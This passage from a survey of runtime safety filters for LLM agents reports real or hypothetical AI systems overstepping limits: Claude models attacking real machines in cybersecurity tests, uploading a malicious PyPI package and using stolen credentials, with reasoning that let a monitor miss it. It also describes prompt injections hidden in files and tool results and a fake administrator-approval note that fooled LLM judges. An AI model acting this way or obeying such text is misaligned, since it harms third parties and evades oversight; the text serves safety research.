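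Two further assumptions are that HALT is always available and harmless, and that the environment responds to a call the same way whichever agent makes it. The first assumption is reasonable for file management, but it would fail for an agent steering a car.

### Tests in a file system

In the file-system test, an agent had to change a production file after receiving confirmation. It could read, write, delete and send files, and change permissions. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous.

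A filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact estimated the risk as zero and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4.2% of the state-action pairs and stopped the adversary. A simpler rule that forbade any call seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it ruled out 80.2% of the pairs.

Seven agents then ran behind the same filter for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent and the others were language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In some episodes, an instruction hidden in a file told the agent to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the agents caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes. With it, they caused no harm in any of the 1,050 episodes.

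The filter also raised the success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters from 3.3% to 38.7%. The model repeatedly tried to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked the call and prompted it again, the model sought the confirmation. The smallest model, at its most predictable setting, never succeeded with or without the filter.

An agent with no harmful outcomes in 150 episodes has a rate of harm of at most 2% under these conditions, with 95% confidence. Pooling all 1,050 episodes lowers the bound to 0.29%, but only for the average over the seven agents. The bound is looser for rarer conditions. The 7-billion-parameter model encountered the hidden instruction in 39 episodes and never failed, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7% under attack.

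The theorem gives a much stronger guarantee than the count because it covers every agent, but it relies on the engineer's lists. The experiment hardly tests those lists, because the researchers built the sandbox themselves and chose facts that track exactly the sequences of calls that count as harm there. A real file system can be damaged in ways that no listed fact describes.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

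Baheri and Wei's filter is a gate, a program that allows or blocks each call before it takes effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines which rules a gate can enforce without ever interfering with an agent that obeys them.

The gate can enforce a rule that daily transfers to one recipient must not exceed $1,000. If the agent has already sent $900 that day and proposes to send $200 more, the call would break the rule, so the gate blocks it. A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation is harder to enforce, because when the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, but blocking the payment may stop an agent that would have confirmed it.

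Ray generalizes this example by proving that a gate can enforce a rule if and only if every violation happens at a definite step and the gate has enough memory to recognize that step in advance. The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to factual questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list.

Rules can also be too expressive for their authors to check. If rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can decide in general whether a set of rules ever forbids anything. Ray identifies a smaller class of rules for which a program can decide this, including spending caps, quotas, and requirements to authenticate before accessing data.

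#### When a judge has to decide

Some rules depend on a judgment, such as whether an email contains personal information. For these rules, the gate needs a judge, usually a language model, and the judge makes mistakes. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls. The information available about a call sets a minimum rate of wrongful blocks for each rate of misses, and Ray notes that combining judges that use the same information cannot lower this minimum.

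Calibrating a fallible judge on known violations can guarantee a limit on risk, but it requires many examples. Ray's basic certificate divides the permitted risk by the number of steps. For a 20-step task with a permitted risk of 5%, the judge may miss at most 0.25% of violations. Certifying that rate with this kind of calibration requires at least 399 known violations, even if the judge catches them all.

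Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, of which 35 were violations. When the permitted miss rate was 5%, the calibrated gate blocked every instruction, whichever judge it used. This would have happened even with a perfect judge, because each calibration used only about half of the 35 violations, too few to certify a 5% miss rate. At 10%, a gate using Gemma-2-9B as the judge missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

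The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the calibration examples. An attacker can break this assumption by changing what the judge reads. When Ray added a short note claiming an administrator's approval, miss rates at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

#### Why blocking changes later behavior

A blocked agent usually tries something else. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Logs recorded without a gate are the same for both systems, so nobody can predict from these logs how well a gate will work. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids this problem because its worst case includes agents that react to a block.

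Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions hidden in tool results try to hijack the agent. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate reduced this to 4, but it intervened on 78% of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate intervened on 12% of calls and let 30 attacks through, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

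Ray also compared runs of the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. For the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Chance can also change the course of a run, but counting how many recorded attacks a gate would have blocked misses the attacks that succeeded only with the gate.

### Rules about the order of events

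Many workplace rules concern the order of events, which temporal logic can express with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules while the language model is still writing its tool call. Under one rule, an agent may look up an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rule into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the proposed call, added to the record of earlier calls, would satisfy it. If not, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different call.

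Agent-C catches violations even when the model has been given the rule. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions forbade it. Agent-C blocked the refund because the shop's records showed a different payment method.

In tests with five language models, Agent-C never permitted a call that violated its rules. Its design ensures this, so the result confirms that the software works but not that the rules cover every harmful call. With Qwen3-32B, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

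Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, add guidance to the blocking. Their example is a travel agent with these rules:

- It must not book a trip until it has checked the distance.
- If the distance is under 500 km, it must never book a flight for that route.
- It must eventually make a successful booking.

MENTOR turns such rules into a game between the agent and its environment. It marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. This is the same distinction as the one between the failure set and the unsafe set. It also marks the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing. If the agent tries to book too early, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance.

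The third rule requires something to happen eventually, which Ray's gates cannot enforce. MENTOR handles this rule by blocking the agent from declaring the task finished until it has made the booking. This works for a task with a definite end, but the agent can still run out of permitted calls without booking anything.

A checker that sees the whole plan in advance can also check whether a required step will eventually happen. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on a system in which a language model first writes its plan as a short program. Before any tool runs, *CaMeLoT* converts the program into a finite model and examines every path through that model. It can reject a plan in which an incident ticket might stay open forever, and it gives the language model the offending path so that the plan can be repaired. The finite model allows loops to repeat any number of times,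 so the check may reject some safe plans. It also can't settle conditions that depend on values known only at runtime, so it leaves them to the original system, which checks them during execution.

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses temporal logic but gives no guarantee. It has a language model extract rules from policy documents, then learns a weight for each rule because some may be wrong. The filter allows an action if the weighted rules make it look sufficiently safe compared with not acting. On a benchmark, it identified 90.1% of the violated rules and had a false-positive rate of 4.8%, but these rates could be worse for other policies or attacks.

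### Whether agents still finish their tasks

A filter has limited value if it prevents harm only by stopping the agent from doing its work. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Verifier Tax*, using simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model checked each proposed tool call against the company's rules and sent rejected calls back for revision. In the shop, with the larger of two models, the checker intercepted 94% of the calls that broke the rules. Agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation in most settings, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

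Sah and colleagues' results don't show that the checker ruined the agents' work, because the agents were poor at these tasks even without it. Without the checker, the larger model completed no tasks without a violation, and adding the checker barely changed its overall success rate. Sah and colleagues stress how rarely agents recovered after a rejection, but episodes with a rejected call and no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither problem.

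Other studies found that enforcement led agents to complete more tasks correctly. The figures in this table come from different task sets and measures, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Study | Agent and task | What counts as success | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, shop | Task done, no violation | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Sah and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, airline | Task done, no violation | 0.7% | 4.7% |
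| Kamath and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, shop | Task done, no violation | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | Task done, no violation | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Anand and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, shop | All five attempts comply | 21% | 40% |
| Anand and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, shop | All five attempts comply | 23% | 26% |
| Ray | 7-billion-parameter agent, AgentDojo | Task done | 25.4% | 18.0% |

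Ray's strict gate relied on a fallible judge and intervened on most calls. Agent-C and MENTOR check precise rules, so they rarely stop a harmless call. Following the rules is also part of the task in these benchmarks, so a filter that makes the agent identify the customer first can turn a failed task into a successful one.

Guidance also seems to help. On a set of office tasks, Gemma 4 complied in all five attempts 51% of the time without a filter and 72% with MENTOR. AgentSpec, an older system that blocks calls without suggesting the next step, reached 62% with rules written by MENTOR's translation process. Anand and colleagues observed that agents often repeated the same blocked call when the filter gave no guidance.

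In the simulated shop, the larger model used made-up identifiers in 93.7% of episodes, the most common violation in the study by Sah and colleagues. When one customer declined to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, and the shop accepted this. As a simple improvement, Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. The gate would not need a language model, because it could check identifiers against the conversation record.

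### Translating policies into rules

Precise enforcement depends on someone turning a written policy into precise rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified this step as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Most of the review's main conclusions, including the one about task completion under enforcement, rest on only one or two studies each, so the review gives them its lowest certainty rating.

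More recent models can do better, at least on short policies. When Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for the shop from the policy text, the agent complied with the policy and completed tasks exactly as often as with handwritten rules. MENTOR uses several language models to write rules, invent test cases and revise the rules until they agree with the tests. Anand and colleagues found that this requires a strong model and point out that agreement with the test cases doesn't prove the translation correct. If the models misread the policy in the same way when writing the rules and the tests, MENTOR will enforce the wrong rule every time.

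## Priors over world models and the specification of harm

Rules for tool calls cover only the dangers their writers thought of. A more general kind of prior is a probability distribution over theories of how the world works, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. As observations come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the theories that predicted them best, and the updated weights are called posterior weights.

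Suppose an agent proposes to delete a backup, and three theories fit what it has seen so far.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Another server holds a second copy | 0.90 | 0 |
| A tape archive holds a second copy | 0.09 | 0 |
| There is no second copy | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The weighted average is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so an agent that accepts risks of up to 1% would delete the backup. A more cautious rule uses the highest prediction among the plausible theories, but someone has to decide which theories count as plausible. If the rule keeps theories with at least 5% of the top theory's weight, it drops the no-copy theory and gives a risk of 0, which is lower than the average. If it keeps those with at least 1%, it gives 0.8.

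### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its theories by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. The agent then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those theories. In the backup example, β = 0.95 keeps only the two theories in which a second copy exists, while β = 0.995 keeps all three.

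Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it also has a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted policy. Before each action, the agent randomly draws one theory of the world and one theory of how the mentor behaves, according to their weights. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses the action when the agent's worst-case reward is zero whatever it does.

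The main safety theorem applies to any event E that has never happened, such as the loss of a company's only customer database. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w_E is the prior weight of a "catastrophe theory", which matches the true theory until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward. Until E happens, both theories predict the same observations, so no data can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the catastrophe theory stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then prefers another action or hands over to the mentor.

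Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, as long as its set of theories includes a catastrophe theory for every event that a computer could recognize within certain limits on time and memory. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent is also reluctant to cause the first cure of a disease.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is 0.0001 and the designer wants to limit the risk to 1%, β must be at least 0.999999. A long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action can help by raising the weight of the true theory, and the catastrophe theory's weight rises with it.

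Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. The mentor also has to avoid causing E, and the agent can be computed in practice only with very simple sets of theories.

### A guardrail that refuses

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to a guardrail that checks another agent's actions. The guardrail rejects an action if any plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a threshold C. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the backup example, this fraction is 0.09/0.99, or about 9%, for the tape theory and 1% for the no-copy theory. The highest probability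 of harm under any plausible theory is therefore 0 with α = 5% and 0.8 with α = 1%, as before.

Their theorem requires

α < δ · w,

where w is the prior weight of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action, at every step, is then no higher than the guardrail's estimate. The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's weight. Misleading observations can raise this number, but Bayes' rule ensures that it doesn't rise on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory's weight stays above δ · w. Since all the weights sum to 1, this is enough to keep it on the plausible list.

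The theorem also limits the choice of α. For 95% confidence, α = 1% is valid only if the true theory had a prior weight above 0.2, and α = 5% is never valid. With a million equally likely theories, α has to be below 0.00000005. Almost any theory, however far-fetched, can then block an action unless the data have practically ruled it out. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

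They tested the guardrail on a simple simulated task with ten actions and a reward rule drawn from 1,024 equally likely candidates. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion, which ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. The agent died often when α was close to 1. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the weighted average. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, and at such values the guardrail is safe but not very useful.

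The threshold C applies to each action separately, like the risk limit in the bridge experiments, so even a guardrail with access to the true theory let the agent die often when C was 0.1. Refusal also has to be safe, as in the abstention problem that Liaw and Plaut studied. In the simulation, rejecting every action simply ended the episode.

### When the true theory is missing

Both theorems assume that the prior gives the true theory positive weight. If the true theory is left out, the posterior tends to settle on the theories that fit the data best overall, and these may still be wrong about a rare disaster. The forum essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this assumption brings back the original problem. Someone would have to show that the system's model of the world is adequate in order to confirm that the set of theories includes one that is right about every relevant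 harm, and showing this is most of what a safety guarantee was meant to do.

Designers can make an omission less likely by using a much larger set of theories, such as all those a computer program can express. But the true theory then has a tiny prior weight, so the guardrail has to account for extremely unlikely theories. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly over such a set, either.

### A simulation that was real

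In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

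A Bayesian guardrail would have needed at least two theories here, one in which the network is simulated and one in which it is real. Suppose the prompt justified a weight of only 1% for the real-network theory, under which the upload has a 0.8 probability of causing harm. These are the numbers from the backup example, so a guardrail with α = 1% would have blocked the upload from the start. Five independent clues, each three times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one, should then have raised the weight to 71%.

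Mythos 5 handled the evidence differently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, but the September assessment concluded that their reasoning was biased. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. Stronger evidence of a real network made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the false statement in the prompt explains only part of its behavior. Anthropic also blames recklessness, meaning that the model pursued its task even when doing so could cause harm.

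A guardrail can fail by relying on the same false assumption as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior in tests. Isolating the test environments from the internet works whatever the model concludes about its surroundings, and Anthropic believes that doing so, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

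Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Understanding the environment was not enough to prevent the attack, because the model was wrong about which actions were acceptable.

### Defining harm

Even a perfect theory of the world can't predict harm until someone defines harm. Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no variable and leave open how to obtain one from a description in ordinary language. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice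 that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs.

Designers often use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of customer complaints. This number may track harm well until an agent tries to minimize complaints, since the agent could do so by making the complaint form hard to find.

A list of forbidden actions is not enough either, because the same action, such as deleting a backup, can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests this by adding a cue about the state of the world that reverses which action is safe. One guardrail in the study, a language model that compared each action with a fixed policy without seeing the context, had a false-positive rate of 25%.

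Records of past harm are also ambiguous about what counts as harm. Suppose one theory defines harm as the loss of a file, and another defines it as a log entry that reports a loss. Both theories fit the data equally well as long as the log works. If an agent disables the log, later observations will favor the theory about log entries, because those observations come from the log. Bengio and colleagues point out that a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories until the log first fails. It can therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the log, provided the theory about real losses also defines tampering as harm.

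*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes treating vague instructions in a similar way. Its guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This protects against choosing the wrong interpretation, but it also means that any one strict interpretation can block an action. A rule against sharing personal information could then stop an assistant from passing on a colleague's work address.

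### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework, which they call guaranteed safe AI, with three parts:

- A **world model** predicts how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

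Baheri and Wei's certificate for tool-using agents is a small example whose world model is a finite list of states. The framework ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from people's intuitive judgments to a complete account of what humans might want.

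Critics object mainly to the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about a simplified model are not proofs about the world. For example, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run correctly, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather developers study specific threats directly.

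Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over 1,000 steps is still safe with at least about 90% probability, although someone has to justify the 0.01% figure. They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated harmful plans would itself need accurate predictions, so sufficiently good models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose, while an attacker needs accurate predictions for only one.

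A co-author's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes the stronger point that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is sound, meaning that all its predictions are true. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the exact temperature. The reply also recommends a monitor that compares predictions with observations and switches to a backup controller when they diverge. The earlier fan experiment with a quadrotor showed that this can work if the first errors appear while there is still time to react.

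The two sides disagree about how far such approximations can go. One proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply suggests a narrower test, which would reject a virus if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would avoid simulating a whole body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies and miss toxins that work outside cells.

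The reply concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. It recommends the approach for areas that scientists already understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. One of a general-purpose agent's tools could still have a safety guarantee, but the guarantee would not cover everything the agent might say or do.

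### Bounds and models built so far

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as still challenging to construct. Researchers have since computed some rigorous bounds for much narrower questions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt, where a classifier or a person judges whether the response is harmful.

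The method searches the tree of possible responses. If a response becomes harmful after three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, that branch contributes 0.001 to the total probability of harm. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far gives a lower bound on that total. The method uses the model's hidden states to guide the search, but the bound is valid even if the guidance is poor, because it counts only branches the judge classifies as harmful.

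A lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous, but guaranteeing that it is safe requires an upper bound. Ordinary sampling can provide an upper bound, as in the earlier check of reachability filters, but only for a single prompt.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the broader problem of approximating a posterior over statements about the world. The planned system, Scientist AI, would learn from data that separate facts from claims. For example, it would record that a person said a drug is safe, and separately estimate whether the drug is safe. LawZero, which is developing the system, plans to use it as a guardrail for other AI systems.

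The paper's theorem concerns the risk that training produces a predictor that hides harm in pursuit of a goal of its own. It limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because a serious deception requires many coordinated errors. They argue that C should be small too, because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. The theorem doesn't establish either value.

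The theorem also measures danger according to the ideal posterior, not the real world. If the data don't reveal a hazard, an honest predictor can miss it without violating the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or hidden instructions in the input. The paper sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but gives no complete algorithm for it.

Other researchers train agents' world models without such guarantees. *DreamGuard* (2026) predicts how a proposed action would change the agent's situation and scores both the immediate danger and the risk built up over earlier steps. It then allows, holds or blocks the action. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that a verifier can also analyze. It cites early methods that measure how much accuracy a simplified model loses, but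 the combined system is still a proposal.

Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026) reported that world models for language-model agents were unreliable at predicting safety-critical risks, especially many steps ahead. Even when the researchers had verified the predictions for individual actions, agents still violated safety rules later in a task.
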